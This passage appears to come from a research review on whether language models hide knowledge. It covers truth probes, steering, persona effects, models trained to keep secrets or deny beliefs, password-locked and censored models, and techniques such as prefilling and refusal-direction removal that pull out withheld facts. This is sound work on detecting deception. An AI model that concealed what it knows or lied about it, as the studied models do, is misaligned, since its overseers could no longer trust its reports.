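*TruthfulQA* counts a refusal to comment as truthful, so a model can score higher by becoming more cautious. Li and colleagues also report a combined score that penalizes uninformative answers, and their results suggest that caution explains only part of the gain. In Vicuna, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while the share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined scores by these figures, fell from about 93% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy, which leaves less room for evasion, rose by only 5.6 points. Many of the questions also invite a popular myth, so a model that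 habitually contradicts the question could give answers that count as both truthful and informative.

Sadeghi and Becker separated caution from recall more directly. They asked their three models 4,000 questions about obscure facts and steered the models towards the activations typical of questions they could not answer. They called a wrong answer uncertain if it appeared in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it appeared in at least four. Steering turned 18–44% of the uncertain errors into "I don't know" or a similar reply, but only 2–5% of the confident ones. Random directions with the same side effect turned 1–9% of the uncertain errors into such replies.

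For some wrong answers, at least one of the five samples had been correct, so the model could evidently produce the right answer. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as small pushes between nearly tied answers, not as retrieval of a fact. A test that counted "I don't know" as truthful would have shown a clear improvement.

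Basu and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness. It counts corrected misses and lost detections but not new false alarms among the 256 harmless cases. A vector that only made the model more likely to raise an alarm in any case would correct many misses and lose few detections. At half the strength of the best result, a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections, so the vector did more than disturb the model. But a random direction has no tendency to raise alarms, so this control cannot rule out that the vector made alarms more likely in all cases.

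It is harder to rule out that the vector only promotes one answer word. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, adding the vector made TRUE more likely and subtracting it made FALSE more likely, but a vector that only promoted the word TRUE would do the same. They edited the activations at the end of the statement, before the point where the model answers, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. A stronger test would ask the model whether the statement is false. If the vector represents truth, adding it should then make the model say No.

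*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a reason to take this explanation seriously. It reports that steering with a difference in means works when the direction lines up with the model's output, and approximates the effect as

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

where d is the added vector and C converts an activation into logits. If this approximation were exact, the vector would add the same amounts to the logits for every question. Steering would then be no different from moving a cut-off, and could not improve how well the logit margin ranked true statements above false ones.

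Tiwari and colleagues' results show how difficult it is to tell whether an intervention changes the model's use of its knowledge or just pushes it towards one answer. In one test of 800 answers, removing the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally given 710 True answers and only 90 False ones, but the removal still changed 12% of the True answers and 4% of the False ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The researchers take the consistent direction of the changes as a sign that the features influence the answer. They do, but a constant push towards False would also produce this pattern. Lowering the model's margin for True over False by a constant, until it gave as many False answers as it did after the removal, would show whether the same statements changed.

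Park and colleagues have better evidence against a preference for particular labels. They trained their probes on *TruthfulQA*, with four options numbered 1 to 4, and applied them to BBQ-Age, with three options lettered A to C. Agreement between the model and the knowledge probe still rose by 5.7 points, which makes a preference for a particular number or letter unlikely. The result does not exclude a preference for non-committal options, which could help on both tests. Most transfers between datasets also had little success.

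Li and colleagues tried their *TruthfulQA* vectors on three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 had written the wrong answers and the datasets supplied the right ones, so a vector that favoured one style of writing could have raised accuracy. MMLU doesn't have this problem because the test supplies all the options.

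The last explanation concerns where the correct answer comes from. Li and colleagues added the same vector to every question, and one vector cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions. If it turns many wrong answers into specific right ones, most of the information must come from the model. An edit that depends on the question can add much more information. In an extreme version in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the researchers add or subtract the vector depending on the correct label of each trial. If such an edit produced correct answers, they might come from the label rather than the model.

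KAPPA lies between these extremes. It doesn't use the correct answer to the question being asked, but its knowledge probe was trained on correct answers to similar questions. The edit makes the model's choice follow the probe's, so if the probe has learned a test's conventions from its labels, the edited model will reproduce them too. The rise in accuracy shows that the model's choice responds to the edit, but it adds little evidence about the model's knowledge beyond the probe's own accuracy.

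A researcher could test this by training the "knowledge" probe on arbitrary labels, such as whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and applying the same edit. If the edit steered the model just as well, the method would be a general way of controlling the model's choices, and its success with correct labels would not show that the model had been about to use the right answer.

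## Whose knowledge is measured: the model's or that of a character it plays

Anyone who trains a truth probe or a steering vector needs to know whose view of the truth it captures. A model needs to represent what conspiracy theorists believe in order to predict their writing, and what a user hopes to hear in order to please that user. On simple facts such as the location of Paris, these beliefs and hopes usually match the truth, so a probe trained on simple facts could be tracking any of the three.

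### Four targets

Take the statement "A goldfish forgets everything within a few seconds". It is false, but suppose that most people believe it. In one conversation, the model plays a fairground stallholder who believes it, and the user, who has been teaching a goldfish tricks, hopes it is false. In another, the model plays a biologist who knows it is false, and the user, who keeps a goldfish in a tiny bowl, hopes it is true. A perfect probe for each target would report the following:

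| Target | What the probe tracks | Stallholder | Biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the statement is true | False | False |
| Speaker's belief | Whether the person or character whose words the model is writing believes it | True | False |
| Common belief | Whether most people believe it | True | True |
| Asker's wish | Whether the person asking wants to hear it | False | True |

One conversation would not be enough to tell the probes apart, because with the stallholder a truth probe gives the same result as a probe for the asker's wish, and with the biologist it gives the same result as a probe for the speaker's belief.

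Researchers have found traces of all these targets in activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes on Mistral-7B that estimate what a particular character believes. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that earlier probes found as consistency with most of the training data, which is closer to common belief. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that activations predict how strongly a reasoning model favours the correct answer over a user's wrong suggestion, explaining 74% of the variation in the best case. This leaning is not quite the same as the user's wish, since a model can represent the wish without acting on it.

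These targets are easy to confuse in an experiment. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that comparing correct with incorrect user opinions probably identifies components that represent truth rather than the user's opinion. A target may also have more than one direction. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model gives in to a user about a fact, then tested them on cases where it gives in about an opinion. The AUROC was 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B.

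### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which a character's answers differ from the truth by design. They made 12 sets of two-answer questions, five on arithmetic and seven on other subjects. They then fine-tuned eight models of 0.4 to 12 billion parameters on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a rule that produced systematic errors when it contained the name Bob.

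| Question set | Alice says yes if | Bob says yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum is correct | The result is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemispheres | The city is in the northern hemisphere | The city is east of Greenwich |
| Capitals | The city is the capital of its region | The city is the largest in its region |
| Reviews | The review is positive | The review contains any of 2,000 positive words |

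Sydney is in the southern hemisphere and east of Greenwich, so the model should answer No for Alice and Yes for Bob.

A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to report either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the two are the same for Alice. This is like the ambiguity between ARC's direct translator and human simulator. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which one it learned. Mallen and colleagues measured the result with

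gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A final-layer probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, and a final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers to Bob's prompts sets the floor. The best method, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

In a harder test, the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. This percentage ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on hemispheres and reviews. It means little for capitals and book authors, because the models had barely learned Bob's errors and there was almost no gap to recover.

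Probes on middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, when tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on. This choice requires no labels for Bob's prompts.

The later layers still contain the correct answer. A final-layer probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. But a probe trained on Alice's prompts may have learned a direction that follows the output rather than the correct answer.

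Contrast-consistent search rarely switched to Bob's answers, but it was less accurate to begin with. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions. In tests on Mistral 7B with more varied wording, it recovered nothing, while the supervised probes still recovered at least 70%.

### What an installed quirk shows about natural errors

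The fine-tuning in these experiments taught the model both Bob's errors and Alice's correct answers, so there was always a right answer to find. But a model that repeats a popular misconception may never have learned the correct answer, or it may have learned both versions without anything as clear as a name to indicate which one to use.

The quirk also makes it easy for a model to work out the correct answer first and change it later, because whether it should make an error depends on one word in the prompt. Some natural errors look similar, such as the letter counts that small models encoded and then suppressed. But the quirky models are a poor guide to errors like Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with users, where the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer.

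The fine-tuning method also matters. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with LoRA. Natural errors come from pretraining, which shapes every weight in the model.

Some of Bob's answers are correct answers to the question in the prompt. In the hemisphere prompt, the model is asked "Does Bob think that" a city is in the northern hemisphere. If Bob goes by longitude, the model is right to say that he thinks Sydney is. In these cases, the experiment shows that a probe can recover the truth when the model is asked about someone's belief. This is different from recovering the truth when the model says something false.

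### Does the truth direction follow the character?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model playing a character such as Charles Darwin comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. For each of 15 historical characters, they collected false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scored both sets with probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

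Prompts and worked examples made models speak in character but had little effect on the scores. Fine-tuning had effects of very different sizes. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Fine-tuning | Rise in probe score | Model defends the claim when challenged | Model reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
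| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Deeper character training teaches the model a written account of the character's outlook and then trains it on descriptions of itself in that role. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice. The rise in probe score for emergent misalignment is for claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the model trained on 300 answers seems to have been acting, because among statements its character would have accepted, it defended 65% of the true ones but only 14% of the false ones.

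Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that separated falsehoods a character would believe from those it would reject. This direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model could thus represent the character's beliefs without changing what it represented as true. However, the researchers put the statements in the user's turn, so the probe was applied to claims the character had not made. They report that moving the statements to the model's turn did not significantly change the results.

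In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the characters made the false statements themselves. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" had an AUROC of 0.901 in Llama 3.3 70B, but this fell to 0.328 when correct and false answers followed the same character prompt. In that case, the probe usually ranked the character's falsehoods as more truthful than correct answers.

Their own probe scored 0.976. Its training examples included questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, and each answer was labelled by whether it was factually correct, so the probe could not use obedience as a stand-in for truth. In a separate test where correct answers broke a formatting instruction and wrong answers followed it, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance. Whether a probe follows the character therefore depends partly on its training examples.

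Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, took a similar precaution and still found reversals. They trained a probe on yes–no questions in Gemma 3 27B, including some asked after the user had declared an "opposite day" and requested reversed answers. They then added up, over a set of questions,

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

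where φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score wrong answers higher.

In one test conversation, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 78% to 0%. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the margin for questions on that subject rose and fell with the side the model was taking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play, not as changes in the model's knowledge. The margins changed much less after the model had written a science-fiction story, which supports this interpretation because writing a story does not require the model to become one of the characters.

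Some of the reversals may have a simpler cause, which is that the right answer can depend on the character. "Do you experience qualia?", for example, is about the subjective experience of whoever is speaking. This explanation works less well for questions about chakras. Context can also affect a probe without any role-play. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that earlier sentences often changed a probe's output for a later one even when they should have had no bearing on its truth.

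The evidence suggests that the truth direction mostly stays the same for established facts when a model briefly adopts a character, but can shift to match the character's views on claims that a long conversation has made part of the role. The studies also differ in models, topics and probes. Applying von Klinski and colleagues' probe to the conversation about chakras would help show whether the context or the probe explains the reversal.

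### Is the assistant another character?

These studies treat the default assistant as the model and every other character as a role it plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the assistant is a role too. In their account, a model learns to simulate many people and fictional characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but are more doubtful that the underlying language model has beliefs.

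Several findings fit this view. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained to use archaic bird names that then said the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the activations of three models playing 275 roles. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the Assistant lies close to helpful professionals, along a direction that exists before post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on stories about human characters can pass their traits on to the Assistant.

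If the assistant is one character among many, "the model's own knowledge" may refer only to what this character believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief in nearly this way, as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They also discarded questions that the assistant answered incorrectly, so its beliefs match the truth throughout their data. Their probe's high score could therefore come from tracking either one.

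On the other view, all characters draw on a shared store of facts, and each role determines how the model uses it. Marks and colleagues' comparison with fiction is compatible with this view. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better or may share the mistake. An author who knows better could write another character who gets it right. The model's own knowledge would then be whatever it could use to write at least one character, even if the assistant character never says it.

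A model can give a character information the character should not have. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes, including one in which a character who knows no Spanish overhears mechanics discussing a mirror in a warehouse in Spanish. Each scene had a second version with a different object and place, to measure how often a character would guess correctly. In 11 open models, characters used information from speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Most of the models could correctly identify what the character had perceived.

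Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, but they could still have a shared store, because a model can have access to a fact and keep it out of a character's lines. The hidden facts were also in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts learned in training. *CHARM* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to testing those facts by asking historical characters about modern concepts.

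More direct tests would look for cases where the two views make different predictions:

| Test | Separate knowledge for each character | Shared store of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model a new fact only in one character's voice, then ask another character who could plausibly know it | The other character does not know it | The other character knows it |
| Train a truth probe on the assistant and apply it to a character with false beliefs | The probe follows the character | The probe stays with the facts |
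| Find questions that the assistant gets wrong and another character gets right, then probe the assistant | Only the assistant's answer is present | The correct answer is present too |

On the second test, Mallen and colleagues' middle-layer results and Sturgeon and colleagues' results for lightly trained characters favour a shared store. The reversals in long conversations are evidence against a store that every probe can read in the same way. The third test would be the most informative because it separates the truth from the assistant's beliefs, but a probe trained on correct answers might supply the answer itself.

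Knowledge may also be partly shared between characters, as preferences seem to be. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one character's preferences predicted another's with an average correlation of about 0.44, although the directions for different characters were only weakly aligned. Characters could similarly share most facts about geography but have separate beliefs about themselves.

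The distinction affects what counts as hiding something. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training teaches the model to deny knowing the results of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. A perfect probe for the speaker's belief would detect the results in Alice's case but not in Bob's, because Bob does not know them. A probe for a store of knowledge that both characters share would detect them either way.

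## Telling concealment from ignorance: models trained to withhold what they know

A model that denies knowing the results of the 2024 Olympics may be hiding them or may never have learned them, and its reply is the same in both cases. To check whether a method can distinguish the two, researchers need models whose knowledge they can establish without that method. They can plant a secret in a model and confirm that the model uses it, or study a model whose developers trained it to avoid certain subjects but which sometimes answers questions about them correctly anyway. Both kinds of model were trained to withhold answers, so they conceal knowledge in a stronger sense than a model for which a probe merely identifies correct answers more accurately than the output probabilities do.

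### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it.

| Secret | How the model uses it | Where the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word without saying it | Infers it from training conversations that never contain it |
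| An extra instruction, written in an encoding called Base64 | Follows it, for example by replying in Polish | Decodes it from the user's message |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that fits that gender | Infers it from the answers in its training data |

To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave each one a task that required the secret. For example, they let each word model choose which word to give hints about, and a model that had learned "gold" should choose "gold". The trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt. Without the secret in the prompt, the original models performed at or near chance.

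A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various elicitation methods. When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best methods started a reply for the model and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. With these, the auditor found the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which read the model's activations, helped less. No method worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that token.

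Reading activations worked better on ordinary requests, which the model could answer well only by using its secret. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret then, even if the model could use it in the next reply. A probe that finds nothing during a refusal is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the word models for a hint and reading the activation where the reply begins. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also finds that the word can remain in a model's activations when the model keeps it out of its replies.

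A planted secret can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made methods that read activations look far too effective on the word models. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

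The secret may also be easy to guess from the output. In the first experiment in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), 20 models each had a different secret word and gave hints in reply to ten prompts. The logit lens's top guess was right at least once for 35% of the models, or 75% with five guesses per prompt. Another language model that read only the hints found the word at least once for 95% of them. Reading activations was therefore unnecessary here, but it could matter for a secret that leaves fewer traces in the text.

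### Do the models believe what they deny?

A model that uses a secret in one task doesn't necessarily hold it as a belief. Cooney gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to say it as a reflex. Cooney examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

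Cooney's own 13 models state the hidden belief in the reasoning they write before replying, then deny it in the reply. Some of them, for example, assume that the user is a woman. One of these models uses feminine forms when translating a first-person sentence into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly. These models applied this assumption to new tasks much more reliably than Cywiński and colleagues' gender models.

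Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 81–85% when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 50–65% on these models. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney points out that showing a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can detect.

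### Ninety questions about censored subjects

Models with real censorship training avoid some of these problems, because no researcher planted the facts they withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse, change the subject or say something false when asked about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. But they sometimes answer correctly, which is evidence that they know the relevant facts.

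The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. A refusal counted as half accurate, so this selection favoured questions that produced falsehoods over ones the model always refused. To get the correct answers, they had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three answers and another model judged it correct, leaving more than 1,500 facts.

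They then collected ten answers to every question under each elicitation method. The table counts a fact as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it, and as contradicted if they contradicted it more often. Most of the remaining facts never came up in the answers.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
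| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be honest or accurate | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Examples in context | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Steering | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Removing a direction linked to refusals | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Plain-text completion instead of chat | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
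| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

A single answer from the larger model mentioned 45% of the facts on average, and ten answers together recovered 69% without any special method. Several methods raised this to about 85%. The in-context examples were 16 general-knowledge questions with truthful answers the model had given earlier, and the steering vector was the difference in means between honest and dishonest contexts.

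Honesty fine-tuning made the biggest difference to the smaller model, raising the share of recovered facts from 26.5% to 73.2%. In the training conversations, a user asks whether the model's previous reply was honest and unbiased, and the model answers truthfully. Instructing the smaller model to be accurate recovered almost no new facts and raised its refusals from 18% to 35% of replies.

No method eliminated the falsehoods. Even after honesty fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller model's answers contradicted at least one fact. The figures for recovered facts depend on how much a model writes, and plain-text completion produced notably long answers. Length cannot explain the whole improvement, because contradictions also became rarer. GPT-4.1 mini's score is a generous upper bound, because the facts used for scoring came from its own answers.

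Casademunt and colleagues tried two of the methods on much larger models. Adding examples to the context raised the share of recovered facts from 26% to 92% in DeepSeek-R1, from 41% to 87% in MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 67% in Qwen3.5-397B. Plain-text completion recovered even more from MiniMax-M2.5 (92%) and Qwen3.5-397B (81%).

### Did fine-tuning elicit the facts or teach them?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a fact that appears afterwards may have come from the new training. Casademunt and colleagues argue that this cannot have happened here, because their training data had nothing to do with the censored subjects. One fact that appeared was that Charter 08, a Chinese manifesto for democratic freedoms, was inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. The model could not have learned this from training conversations about exam preparation or tenant screening.

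Training on text from a Western model could still have influenced the answers indirectly, so the researchers also tried data written by Qwen models, which generally worked better than data from Claude. The results in the table used data from Qwen3-32B. Plain-text completion, which changes no weights, also recovered 61% of the facts in the smaller model, so most of what fine-tuning recovered was probably already in the model.

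This argument is strong for names, dates and other specific details, but weaker for facts a model could guess. One question is why an incident on the Hong Kong metro in 2019 became a focus of rumours and distrust, and one of the facts to recover is that videos of the incident circulated widely on social media. A model that had merely become more willing to criticise the authorities might state this without knowing anything about the incident. Researchers could test for this by asking about invented incidents, since a model that had learned to assume the worst would describe those too.

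Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change a model's attitude in this way. Alpaca, a standard set of chat questions and answers, also made the Qwen models more truthful, although its designers did not intend it to teach honesty. When the researchers replaced its answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that the original answers may have moved the models towards "non-Chinese values". Training data can therefore affect what a model will say about a subject that does not appear in the data.

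Honesty training can also teach a model to make false confessions. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained a version of Cywiński and colleagues' model that follows encoded instructions. At first it followed 81% of them and admitted to them less than 1% of the time. After training on examples of a model admitting its factual errors, it confessed 59% of the time but followed only 8% of the instructions, so the training had mostly removed the behaviour the model was confessing to. It also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

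Five hundred examples from Alpaca were enough to cause a similar collapse, so the focus on honesty was not responsible for it. In Anthropic's earlier *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, general honesty training raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five test settings. Basani and colleagues note that the paper does not report whether its encoded-instruction models still followed their instructions after this training, so some of the confessions may have been false.

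Censored models are better suited to testing fine-tuning methods than models with planted secrets. A planted secret and its denial come from the same round of training, and further training can easily erase both. Censored models probably learned most of the withheld facts in pretraining and learned to withhold them later, so further training can undo the withholding without erasing the facts. Recovered facts are also easy to verify, because a grader can compare each statement with a known fact, whereas a confession needs a separate check that the model still does what it confesses to.

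### Honesty or disruption

A method can bring out withheld facts by making the model more honest or by interfering with its ability to withhold them. Casademunt and colleagues tested which of these explains the effect of in-context examples by replacing the truthful answers with random chat. Honesty still improved notably, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any earlier conversation in the context. Honesty peaked at 16 examples and was lower at 32.

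A likely explanation is that the models learned to withhold facts mainly when answering the first question in a chat as an assistant. When the situation looks different, this training has less influence, but the knowledge from pretraining is still available. Plain-text completion works in a similar way, by having the model write as a different character. That character can state facts the assistant withholds, which supports the idea that characters draw on a shared store of facts.

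Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had been among the best methods for revealing the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but with Qwen3-32B it recovered 54% of the facts, compared with 69% without any method. Cywiński and colleagues' models had learned secrecy as part of the assistant's role, so switching to the user's role avoided it. Qwen3-32B usually followed the user's words with another assistant reply, which was nearly always censored. A method that works on one model may therefore fail on another, partly because its success depends on how the model learned to withhold information.

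Fine-tuning on honesty data worked better than fine-tuning on ordinary chat, so disruption does not explain the whole effect. But when a method works mainly by disruption, its success gives little reason to expect the model to be more honest about other things. The method could also fail on models trained to withhold information in a wider range of situations.

This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the model has the information. A correct and specific answer is evidence that it does, even if the method obtained the answer by confusing the model. It is harder to interpret a method finding nothing, because the model may be ignorant or the method may have failed to disrupt the model's concealment.

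### Models that judge their own false answers

A model can also reveal what it knows by recognising that an answer is wrong. Casademunt and colleagues showed the Qwen models their own earlier answers and asked them to judge each one as if another model had written it. In a second version, they asked the model directly, as a follow-up question, whether its last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased. These are the balanced accuracies:

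| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Answers by Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, answer presented as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked about its last reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B was nearly as good at judging its own answers as an uncensored model was. The smaller model caught 96% of its untruthful answers but also rejected 29% of the truthful ones. When the researchers asked it about its last reply, it said it had made an error more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its accuracy on that question fell below 50%. The test left out answers that were partly right, so these figures apply only to fairly clear cases.

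If a model writes a false answer and then correctly rejects it, the information needed to reject it can reach the output, so a researcher can find such falsehoods without access to activations. But rejecting an answer may take less knowledge than giving the right one. The model was also asked whether the answer was biased or evasive, and it could recognise official-sounding language without knowing what had happened.

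The probe's results are harder to interpret. It was trained on pairs of conversations in which the assistant made the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate, so it can only have learned the effect of the instruction. Casademunt and colleagues nevertheless take its success as further evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true. On *TruthfulQA*, its AUROC was 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one, close to guessing. The probe may have detected a state associated with misleading answers, but it did not reliably detect truth.

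Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also found that models judge lies better when asked about them in the third person. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families, using situations that pressured a model to contradict its answers to neutral questions. Qwen3-235B could identify its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, while small models did little better than guessing. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked "Did you lie?", and that asking about another AI avoids this.

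Training the models specifically to detect lies had disappointing results. For Gemma 3 models, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Part of the difficulty may be that some of the "lies" were not lies. In one setting, a star marked one of the options in a multiple-choice question. The model chose the starred option, which was wrong, and justified it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, it was ignorant of its reasons rather than concealing them. The labels were also uncertain, and about a quarter changed when GPT-5 checked them.

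### Hidden answers and removed answers

Eliciting an answer proves that a model knew it, but failing to elicit one doesn't rule out concealment. This is a practical problem for unlearning, in which developers train a model further to remove dangerous knowledge, because they need to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped stating it.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, approaches this with an idea from criminal investigation. In a concealed information test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one. Dingeto shows a model a multiple-choice question and records the activation x at the last token of each option. A direction w comes from questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

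w = average of [x(correct option) − mean x(wrong options)]

The recognition score of option j is then

r(j) = w·x(j)

and the option with the highest score is the one that the model "recognises". Suppose the options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.1, and the model answers with the first. The score points to the second option. To measure the disagreement, Dingeto subtracts the score of the model's answer from the highest score, which gives 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. If the model had never learned the answer, the scores would probably be closer together and the difference smaller.

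Recognition is the share of questions on which the highest score belongs to the correct option, and guessing among four options would give 0.25. In eight models that had received a prompt telling them to answer wrongly, recognition was 0.70–0.87 on questions they knew and 0.28–0.40 on questions they didn't. It also stayed high when training had taught the model to withhold answers:

| Model | Recognition of known answers | Comparison with unknown questions |
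|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, locked with a password by other researchers | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after unlearning | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The unlearning rows show results for a method called RMU. Other results were less clear-cut. In Zephyr 7B, recognition fell from 0.91 to between 0.46 and 0.51, depending on the unlearning method. When Dingeto used unlearning to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, recognition in cybersecurity fell to 0.34, below the 0.42 for cybersecurity questions the model didn't know. But recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry.

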